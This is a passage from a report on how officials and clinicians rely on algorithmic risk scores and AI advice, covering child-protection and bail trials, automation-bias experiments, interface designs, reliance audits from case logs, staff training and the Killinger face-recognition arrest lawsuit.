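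Surprisingly, the score seems to have helped teams choose better among families with the same score. Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than uninvestigated children in the control group. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group.

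The teams' notes offer a possible explanation. When the score was available, workers were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills argue that the score summarized the family's history, so workers could focus on what had changed. Nearly all of the benefit came in complex cases, such as those where the notes recorded some uncertainty.

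Workers may also have been judging whether another investigation would help, which is more relevant to a team's decision than the likelihood of removal that the model predicted. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been the subject of an investigation in the previous year, so another might have added little.

Grimon and Mills then estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would probably have done no better than when workers used the score freely, although the difference was too small to be sure of. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children.

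### Other child protection studies

A second trial had somewhat different results. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who had the risk score arranged more foster placements and services for children at the highest predicted risk, but changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial gaps widened.

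These results fit the idea that a score helps staff find the children who need help most. But a foster placement is a severe intervention, and a fall in later reports does not show that every extra placement was necessary. Reports also depend on who sees the child. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found fewer hospital visits but no significant fall in repeat reports. They consider reports a noisy measure of harm.

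The score had much less influence in Douglas County, Colorado. Eiermann and colleagues examined transcripts covering 207 reports and found only two cases in which a score changed a team's decision. In both, a high score (16 in one, 20 in the other) made workers reconsider a plan not to investigate. Across all the cases, the scores and the decisions were not significantly associated.

Workers mostly used the scores to confirm what they already thought. Nobody questioned a score that matched their decision. Workers found scores in the middle of the range useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score differed from their view, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. One worker who was surprised by a score said "for the most part it doesn't change what I think".

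Some of the workers' reasons were much better than others. In four cases they decided against a new investigation because the family was already in contact with a social worker or a parent had been referred to a substance-abuse counsellor. Anyone can check these facts, and they affect whether a new investigation would be useful. By contrast, workers who dismissed a score as inflated "probably because of the alcohol" were guessing at how the model worked.

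*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the score had small effects in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, teams there could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan compared the two sets of meetings using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. The score reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some other families to a less intrusive type of assessment. It had no such effect on higher-risk cases, and the changes faded over time. The study deserves credit for reporting such limited results, since Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial.

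### Allegheny's wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County provides rare evidence on whether staff can tell when a score is wrong. After the county introduced its tool in August 2016, the fault caused some inputs to appear as zero when they should have been higher. Most of the scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. Screeners did not know about the fault, though they could still see the correct records in another system.

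De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. Screeners had clearly begun to use the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the referrals whose corrected scores warranted the high-risk notice, up from 58% before, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

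But screeners did not rely on the score alone. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of families whose score should have been higher and only about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices. More than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that band. Screeners investigated 57% of families who had received the high-risk notice by mistake, a lower rate than the 66% for all families who received it, even though closing such a case required a supervisor's approval.

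A family that received the notice in error was therefore still more likely than not to face an investigation. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied the same fault and found that screeners compensated for scores that were too low but treated scores that were too high much like correct ones. A missing fact may be easier to notice than an exaggerated risk. Screeners may also have been more afraid of leaving a child in danger than of investigating a family unnecessarily.

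De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff who had never worked without the tool could correct its errors as well as staff who had. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected this, although newer screeners followed the scores more closely overall. Neither study shows that screeners were right about the children, since a decision can agree with a corrected score and still misjudge harm. Some of the corrected scores also reflect information that changed later, such as who the alleged abuser was.

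The screeners succeeded because they had the caller's account and the original records in front of them, so they did not need to sense that a score was wrong. An official who sees only a score cannot check it against this information.

### Why the results differ

| Randomised trial | When officials saw the prediction | Effect on decisions | Effect on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, bail | While making the bail decision | Slightly more agreement with the tool | No change in the share of wrong decisions |
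| Large Colorado county, child protection | After hearing the report, before discussing it | Same number of investigations, better chosen | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment |
| Northampton County, child protection | Alongside the case records | More placements and services at the highest risk | Fewer later reports |
| Douglas County, child protection | After discussing the case and reaching a view | Slightly more investigations of high-risk cases | Too few cases to tell |

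The timing of the score may explain part of the difference between the two Colorado counties. In Douglas County, workers were supposed to look at the score after reaching an initial decision, and they then defended that decision. In the larger county, workers heard the score before their discussion, when it could still influence which facts they looked for. But people who see a score early may rely on it too heavily. No trial has directly compared the two orders.

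It also matters whether the score and the human draw on different information. In the larger Colorado county, the model condensed years of records that workers would otherwise have had to search, and used nothing from the current report. Workers knew this, so it was clear what the model covered and what was left to them. Dane County's tool mostly summarises age and criminal history, which a judge can read quickly in the file, and its recommendation gave the judge less reason to look at anything else.

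Other differences come from the organisation rather than the model. Allegheny investigates high-risk referrals by default, which makes following the tool the easier choice. Unlike a judge, who decides alone, teams in Colorado had to agree, so a worker with a weak reason for ignoring a score might have had to defend it to colleagues.

Some of the variation may also be chance. The Douglas County trial overlapped with the pandemic, and even the larger Colorado trial was too small to detect effects on removals. With so few trials, a score's success in one agency is not enough to be confident that it will help in another.

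### When to override

The evidence supports overriding a prediction only when an official has a specific, verifiable fact that the model did not use and that changes the chance of the predicted outcome. A general impression of the person is not enough. No trial has tested this rule directly, but the better bail judges seem to decide this way, and it would rule out most of the other judges' mistakes.

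| Reason for departing from the score | Is it a good ground? |
|---|---|
| "The clinic has confirmed that he starts residential drug treatment on Monday." | Yes, if his risk of reoffending is largely due to drugs |
| "The old allegations are about a father who no longer sees the child." | Yes, if the custody papers confirm it and the model counted him |
| "She has four previous arrests." | No, if the model already uses arrests |
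| "He seemed genuinely sorry." | Rarely, because a brief hearing gives little chance to check |
| "He has broken his leg." | Yes for burglary, but it may make a missed hearing more likely |
| "The family already has a social worker." | It may not change the risk, but it may make a new investigation unnecessary |

Remorse is the hardest of these to assess. It may matter, and models don't include it, but a judge who meets a defendant for five minutes has little to go on except demeanour. If the defendant has already repaid the victim, the judge has evidence of remorse that can be verified.

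To justify an override, a fact must also be strong enough to change the decision. Suppose a model estimates that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing a hearing, and the judge learns that an employer has agreed to drive him there. If this halves the odds from 1:4 to 1:8, the risk falls to about 11%. That changes the decision if the court requires supervision above a 15% risk, but not if the threshold is 5%. The judge should make the same adjustment for the next defendant with a lift to court, and look as hard for facts that raise the risk as for facts that lower it.

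How often officials should override a model depends on what it leaves out. If the model already uses most of the relevant facts, real exceptions will be uncommon, and an official who rejects half of its high-risk predictions should suspect that many of those rejections rest on impressions. But if a child welfare model does not use the current report, every case contains important facts that the model has not considered. Staff should then treat the score as a summary of the family's history and routinely combine it with the new allegation.

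Officials sometimes have a legal or moral reason to depart from a prediction even if they accept it. In Colorado, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history with the agency and a score of 1. A family with a score of 20 should not be investigated if the report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills report that workers practised on examples like these before the trial. A judge who shows mercy to a 19-year-old is likewise making a decision about punishment rather than risk. In such cases the official should leave the estimated risk unchanged and give the legal or moral reason separately, because calling a defendant "low risk", for example, would hide the real reason for the decision.

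Officials sometimes hear of a decisive fact they cannot check in time. A mother may tell a screener late on a Friday that her violent partner moved out last week. If that is true, the score is too high, but a frightened or controlled parent might say the same thing when it is false. The screener should not lower the estimate on her word alone. The original prediction is still the better guide until someone confirms her account, which a phone call to the landlord or a visit that evening could do.

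## Recognising over-reliance and selective reliance

Officials may rely on a tool too much by following wrong outputs, too little by ignoring right ones, or selectively by following only the outputs that fit what they already believed. They can rarely recognise these habits from a single case, because the pattern appears only across many decisions.

| Failure | Example | Sign across many cases |
|---|---|---|
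| Following a wrong output | A screener orders an investigation because of a high score based on another family's records | The official almost never departs from the tool, and the case notes repeat the score without citing the file |
| Ignoring a right output | A nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert after a run of false ones | The alerts the official rejects turn out to be correct as often as the ones the official follows |
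| Following only outputs that fit a prior belief | A caseworker accepts a fraud flag on an immigrant but looks for an innocent explanation when the same flag concerns a local shopkeeper | The same score leads to different decisions for different groups, or the official questions only unwelcome scores |

Automation bias can also lead to a failure to act. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite having information against it, from errors of omission, in which someone does nothing because the system gave no prompt. A nurse who does nothing for a feverish, confused patient because no alert has appeared makes an error of omission. These errors are harder to find afterwards because the record contains no alert to review.

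### How strongly wrong advice affects trained staff

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) reports a well-known experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each looked, using the categories of a standard scale. With each image, they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. This category was correct for all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

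When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones.

The figures probably overstate the problem in an ordinary clinic. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a computer. The simulated advice was also wrong in 30% of cases, and few hospitals would knowingly keep a tool with that error rate.

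*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without software. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as normal without it and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the very experienced readers' apparent resistance to false alarms may be partly due to chance.

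Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, compared good and bad AI advice with no advice. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. On those figures, a tool would lower accuracy overall if more than about one in five of its predictions were biased.

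Later trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in which doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% consulted it. The researchers randomly gave some doctors advice with serious errors inserted and the others error-free advice. Those given the flawed advice reasoned significantly worse about six fictitious patients. The trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

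### Risk scores and stereotypes

Experiments with risk scores have found weaker effects. In one described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), participants who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. Access to the score reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect for high-risk defendants differed by race.

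Seeing a risk score can also change how people weigh risk against other considerations, as Green and Chen found in a 2021 experiment on pretrial release and government loans. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, note that this can undermine a policy even when predictions become more accurate. For example, an official who runs a loan scheme for poor families may start to refuse the families it is meant to help, because the screen shows their risk of default but not their need.

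*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three Dutch experiments on hypothetical decisions about teachers' jobs. The first, with 605 people, found no sign that participants followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. The second, with 904, found what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person.

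The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that civil servants differ from the public in other ways, or that the earlier result was due to chance.

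Court records suggest that selective adherence also happens in practice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia judges who departed from the algorithm's sentencing advice tended to give longer sentences to Black defendants. Bias may explain this, but the judges may also have known relevant facts that the researchers could not see. Selective reliance is difficult to detect in a single case file because a judge who looks for mitigating facts only when the defendant is white may still have a respectable reason for every override.

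### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and expressed effects in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), as most officials in this field do.

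Much depended on who was better to begin with. When the AI was better alone, adding a human made the result worse than the AI's (g = −0.54). When the human was better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). One set of experiments in the analysis shows the pattern clearly:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
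| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This explanation is discouraging for bail courts, where the evidence suggests many judges predict less accurately than a good model.

Their October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost all of them new. As in the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors are likely. The update covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is still more relevant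 to risk scores.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022–23 alone. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because picking the better of two noisy results after the fact tends to exaggerate how good it was. An agency usually doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its model will do better, and the law may require a human to decide anyway, so the gain over unaided staff may matter more than the loss.

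Both analyses suggest dividing the work between people and AI. In the update, human-AI combinations did better when each handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation across studies and may have other causes. In most of the decision experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI and the human each made the whole decision, and the human chose between the answers.

### An experiment with admissions scores

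Lee and colleagues tested whether arbitrary differences between models affect real decisions. At a selective American university in 2022, they trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications to predict who would be admitted. The models were about equally accurate, but their scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, they chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see.

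The officers saw a single score, with no indication that another model disagreed. The experiment therefore tested how much the choice of model affected decisions, not how staff respond when a screen shows uncertainty.

Among applicants with two different scores, about 4.4% were admitted when the higher score was shown, compared with 4.0% when the lower one was. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the two scores did not produce consistently larger effects. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little influence.

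The result rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point, which shows that officers did not follow the scores mechanically. But an effect of one percentage point is still possible, and when only 4% of applicants get in, it would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter, which a rejected applicant would care about.

It is also unclear why the scores mattered so little. Officers may have ignored them, or used them but treated a 6 and a 7 as nearly the same. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications to read early and set no cutoff. The models also predicted the university's own past decisions, so experienced officers may have learned little from the scores. A score that triggers a default, like Allegheny's high-risk notice, could influence decisions far more.

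### Why laboratory and court studies disagree

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. The Wisconsin judge in the bail trial rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail, and in Virginia the scores' influence on sentences declined over time. The court studies and the mammogram experiment measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Dratsch and colleagues planted wrong answers and counted how many radiologists accepted them, while court studies usually count how often judges reject advice, whether or not it is right. A judge could reject half of all recommendations and still accept most of the wrong ones.

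Differences in expertise explain only part of the gap. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust algorithmic advice even when it is more accurate, and that this aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. But radiologists are highly trained too, so the task may matter more. A radiologist can believe that software has detected something real in the image, while a judge may doubt that any formula can predict what a defendant will do next month.

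The stakes also differ, because a radiologist who misreads a test image harms nobody, while a judge who releases the wrong person may face public anger. Fear of blame can lead a judge to reject a low-risk score, unless the judge could adequately defend the release by pointing to the score.

Lee and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that people lean on scores under time pressure, so heavy workloads should have the same effect. But busy judges may have little need of a score if they already use another shortcut. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

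Trust depends on what people have seen the tool do. The radiologists first saw it make ten correct suggestions in a row. Judges get no such demonstration, but they may come to trust their tools more as the tools improve. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. People who often override a tool today may therefore still rely too much on a more accurate one.

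*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an output when it is difficult to verify. The Allegheny screeners could verify outputs against the original records.

Many laws nonetheless assume that a human reviewer will catch a tool's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 such policies from around the world and argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do this. The Allegheny evidence is an exception, at least for scores that were too low. Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a tool. This is sensible because the usual screen design changes meant to improve oversight have a mixed record.

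### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to help users notice when a model's prediction is based on bad reasons. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with these explanations and by 11.3 points without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians' accuracy did not recover even when explanations plainly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

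Explanations may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlights of the relevant areas raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Written reasoning has produced better results in at least one trial. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were right 12 percentage points more often than those who worked without AI. The other two formats brought no clear improvement.

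| What the radiologist saw | Agreed with a right diagnosis | Agreed with a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

The list of five was the most harmful format, perhaps because it looked complete and discouraged radiologists from considering a sixth possibility. But step-by-step reasoning was no better than a bare diagnosis at helping them reject wrong answers. Part of its advantage came from more accurate advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned in steps and 75% when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no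 significant benefit. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that showing doctors a model's reasoning did not undo the harm from its misleading answers.

Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, three times the length of the plain ones. A fluent explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing. For a risk score, a short list of the facts that raised it most, with their dates, is probably more useful than a narrative, because a caseworker can compare it with the file.

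### Displayed uncertainty

In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, although it should help users see when to look harder. Dratsch recommended displaying the probability of each output, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammogram experiment.

A newer trial was more successful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the chatbot's usual accuracy on medical tests, plus an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice. This group's reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors'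 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial does not show which part of the display helped. The ratings came from three other language models, so the traffic light was a second opinion. Those models could catch errors that researchers had planted in ChatGPT's answers, but might miss mistakes that all four systems tend to make. A green light on a shared mistake could make a doctor less careful than no light. The hospital would also have to pay for three more models to review every case.

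An agency with several equally good risk models could show a range, such as "4 to 7", instead of one score. This would be more honest, but an official could then pick whichever end suited their prior view. The agency would need to set a rule for wide ranges in advance, such as requiring staff to base the decision on other evidence.

### Recording a judgement first

Officials who write down their own view before seeing the score cannot simply adopt the tool's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, an online experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. One group had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to click to see it, and a third had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation.

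People who record their own view before seeing the advice may then defend it, as the caseworkers in Douglas County did. Spitzer and colleagues cite medical research in which early suggestions improved diagnoses, while suggestions that came after doctors had formed a hypothesis helped very little. Recording a view first therefore protects people against following wrong advice but also leads them to ignore more correct advice.

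A softer version might keep more of the benefit. The official could note a provisional view, how confident they are and what would change their mind, such as "probably close the referral, unless there were earlier injuries". This takes a minute or two per case, which is practical for a bail hearing but not for a nurse with dozens of alerts. Nobody seems to have compared the softer version with the ordinary one in a public agency.

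### Forced pauses

A forced pause hides the output, or disables the button for accepting it, for a fixed time in the hope that people will use the time to think. Buçinca and colleagues used a 30-second wait in their experiment. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

These results come from a task with little at stake, and a busy official may answer email during the pause. Pausing for 30 seconds on each of 200 alerts takes 100 minutes of staff time, and even a short delay could do harm when a medical alert is urgent. A pause makes most sense just before a severe and avoidable step, such as suspending a benefit, and it is more likely to help if the screen prompts the official to check something specific.

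### Measuring reliance from a case log

An agency can find out how its staff use a tool by sorting past cases by whether the advice was right and whether the official followed it. The overall share of advice that staff follow is not very informative. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate.

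Suppose two officials each handle 250 cases with yes-or-no advice, which is right in 200 of them.

| | A followed | A rejected | B followed | B rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was right (200 cases) | 160 | 40 | 185 | 15 |
| Advice was wrong (50 cases) | 30 | 20 | 5 | 45 |

Both officials follow the advice in 190 cases (76%), but A follows 60% of the wrong advice and B follows only 10%. A makes the right decision in 180 cases (72%) and B in 230 (92%), while always following the tool would give the right decision in 200 (80%). If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, an official improves on the tool only by rejecting wrong advice in more cases than right advice. B rejects wrong advice in 45 cases and right advice in 15, whereas A rejects wrong advice in 20 and right advice in 40.

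A also accepts most of the wrong advice and rejects a fifth of the right advice. Telling A to trust the tool either more or less would fix one problem and worsen the other.

Someone who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, so its count may include mistakes that trainees would have made alone. A provisional judgement in the log helps distinguish these mistakes from those the advice caused. If A had already reached the wrong answer in 18 of the 30 cases, the tool can have changed A's mind in at most 12.

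The agency also needs to know which advice was right. For classifications such as fraud, it can investigate a random sample of the flags that staff rejected as well as those they followed. Otherwise the log will contain few of the cases in which staff wrongly ignored the tool. For forecasts, the agency should compare groups instead. Suppose a judge releases some defendants despite their high-risk scores. If they reoffend as often as other released defendants with the same scores, the judge is probably not identifying safer people. This comparison won't work if the judge detains nearly everyone else with those scores.

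To look for selective reliance, the agency can draw up a separate table for each group it serves. It should compare how often staff follow wrong flags in each group, and how often they follow right ones. Overall rates are not enough, because staff could follow more flags on immigrants simply because more of those flags are correct. But if staff accept 80% of wrong flags on immigrants and 40% of wrong flags on everyone else, the difference can't be explained by more of the flags on immigrants being correct.

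With only 50 pieces of wrong advice, A's true rate of following such advice could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Most agencies will therefore need to combine cases from a whole team, or from several months, before drawing conclusions. A quicker method is to add invented files with known answers to the queue, as airport scanners show staff images of fake weapons, and to tell the official afterwards so that nobody acts on them.

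## Training, time and authority for the decision-maker

Some staff accept a tool's wrong advice because they don't know how to check it. Others know how, but have too many cases or a manager who expects them to agree with the tool. Training helps only the first group, so an agency that relies on human review must also give reviewers enough time to check the tool's output and the authority to reject it.

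### What a person should be able to do

The more coercive the intervention, the higher the standard should be. The table lists what people should be able to do before they use a prediction to detain, arrest, investigate or cut off a benefit.

| Ability | How someone could demonstrate it |
|---|---|
| Say what the model predicts | State the recorded outcome and the period, such as "a court-ordered removal within two years" rather than "abuse" |
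| Convert an alert to a probability | Work out from local figures how many of every 100 alerts are correct |
| Name the model's known failures | Describe two from the validation report, such as more false alerts for older patients |
| Spot a case outside the model's range | Pick out from ten files the people who differ from those in the validation study |
| Seek corroboration | Name evidence that would rarely turn up if the prediction were wrong, and say who holds it |
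| Justify an override | Cite a fact that the model did not use, show how to check it, and estimate how far it changes the risk |

Managers can test these abilities with short questions about the tool their staff use. To test the second, they might ask: "Our tool flags 60% of defendants who miss a hearing and 20% of those who attend. In this court, 15% of defendants miss a hearing. The tool has flagged the next defendant. How likely is he to miss his hearing?"

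About 35% of the defendants the tool flags miss a hearing. Of 1,000 defendants, 150 miss a hearing, and the tool flags 90 of them. It also flags 170 of the 850 who attend, so 90 of its 260 flags are correct. Someone who puts the figure at 60% has confused sensitivity (90 of 150) with positive predictive value (90 of 260), and needs to learn the difference before using the tool in court.

A question on the fourth ability might read: "Our tool counts convictions in this state's records. The defendant moved here from abroad two months ago, and the tool gives her the lowest risk score. What can you conclude from the score?"

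The tool found no convictions for the defendant, but it searched only records where any she had would not appear, so the score provides very little information about her risk. The judge should treat the score as missing and ask whether anyone can get records from her previous country. An answer that calls her high risk is also wrong, because an empty record is not evidence of a conviction.

Staff should take the test again when the agency changes the model or its threshold, since the old answers may then be wrong.

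### *Killinger v. Reno*

The police department in Reno, Nevada, had no policy on face recognition when Officer Richard Jager arrested Jason Killinger on 17 September 2023. Killinger, a long-haul UPS driver, had gone to the Peppermill casino during a break. The casino's software matched his face to a man the casino had banned for sleeping on the premises, and its security staff stopped him.

Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino* quotes body-camera video in which the officer, Jager, says the software shows "a 100% match". Killinger's Nevada driving licence had a different name from the banned man's, and Killinger says he also offered a pay stub and his vehicle registration. Jager phoned his supervisor, Sergeant Carl DeSantis. According to Biometric Update, DeSantis told him to arrest Killinger so that police could check his fingerprints. The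 fingerprints cleared Killinger. Accounts of how long this took range from about four to 11 hours.

Killinger's documents deserved more weight. An innocent lookalike would nearly always carry genuine papers in his own name. The banned man would have papers like Killinger's only if he had built a false identity, complete with a pay stub, and used it to return to a casino that had banned him for falling asleep. CDLLife's *Trucker wrongly detained through casino's AI identification software now suing officer* quotes the defence's argument that people with a fake ID often carry other documents to match it, and that Jager's training had taught him to examine carefully what suspects show him. That training was sensible, but nobody had taught him to question the software's match.

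This Is Reno's *AI facial-recognition lawsuit* (2026) reports that Jager acknowledged under oath at a pretrial deposition that he had received no training on face recognition and arrests. He also apologised to Killinger. He testified that the department's custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses. He has since attended a training session and admitted that he would not make the same decision again. In September 2025, after Killinger had sued, the department held a session and told officers that a face match alone does not give them probable cause.

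Judge Miranda Du ruled in late March 2026 that Killinger could add the city as a defendant. Du also found that Jager has qualified immunity for the arrest itself. Neither ruling decides whether the city is liable. The casino settled separately for an undisclosed sum. In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, by contrast, another judge has so far refused the detective qualified immunity, ID Tech reported.

The remaining claims are still allegations. Killinger accuses Jager of excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricating evidence. His lawyers also claim that Reno officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches because the city never trained them.

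The claim against the city is hard to win. In *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a city is liable for failing to train its employees properly only if that failure showed "deliberate indifference" to people's rights and caused the violation. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the court added that a plaintiff usually needs to show a pattern of similar violations, unless the need for training was obvious. Jager's account of a regular practice may help Killinger show a pattern, but some of the arrests based on face matches may have been constitutional because officers had other evidence.

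Burt reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (2026) that the Innocence Project and the ACLU are supporting Killinger's lawsuit. The case was still open in October 2026, when Burt published *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. An agency need not wait for the outcome to train its staff, since an hour of instruction costs far less than three years of litigation.

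### What training achieves

The best evidence concerns the skill of turning an alert into a probability. People do this better when given counts of people, called natural frequencies, than when given percentages. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007), by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, describes a session with 160 gynaecologists. The doctors learned that 1% of women screened have breast cancer, that a mammogram detects 90% of cancers, and that it wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. They then chose one of four answers for the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

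Only 21% of the doctors chose the right answer, which was about one in ten, slightly worse than guessing. After Gigerenzer taught them to convert the percentages into counts, 87% chose correctly. The session had no control group, and the second test came soon after the lesson, so the results show that doctors can learn the method quickly, but not whether they still use it a year later.

In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours*, Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) studied how long such learning lasts. A computer tutorial taught some people to draw up counts and others to put percentages into Bayes' rule. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems, but the counts group improved more at first and forgot less.

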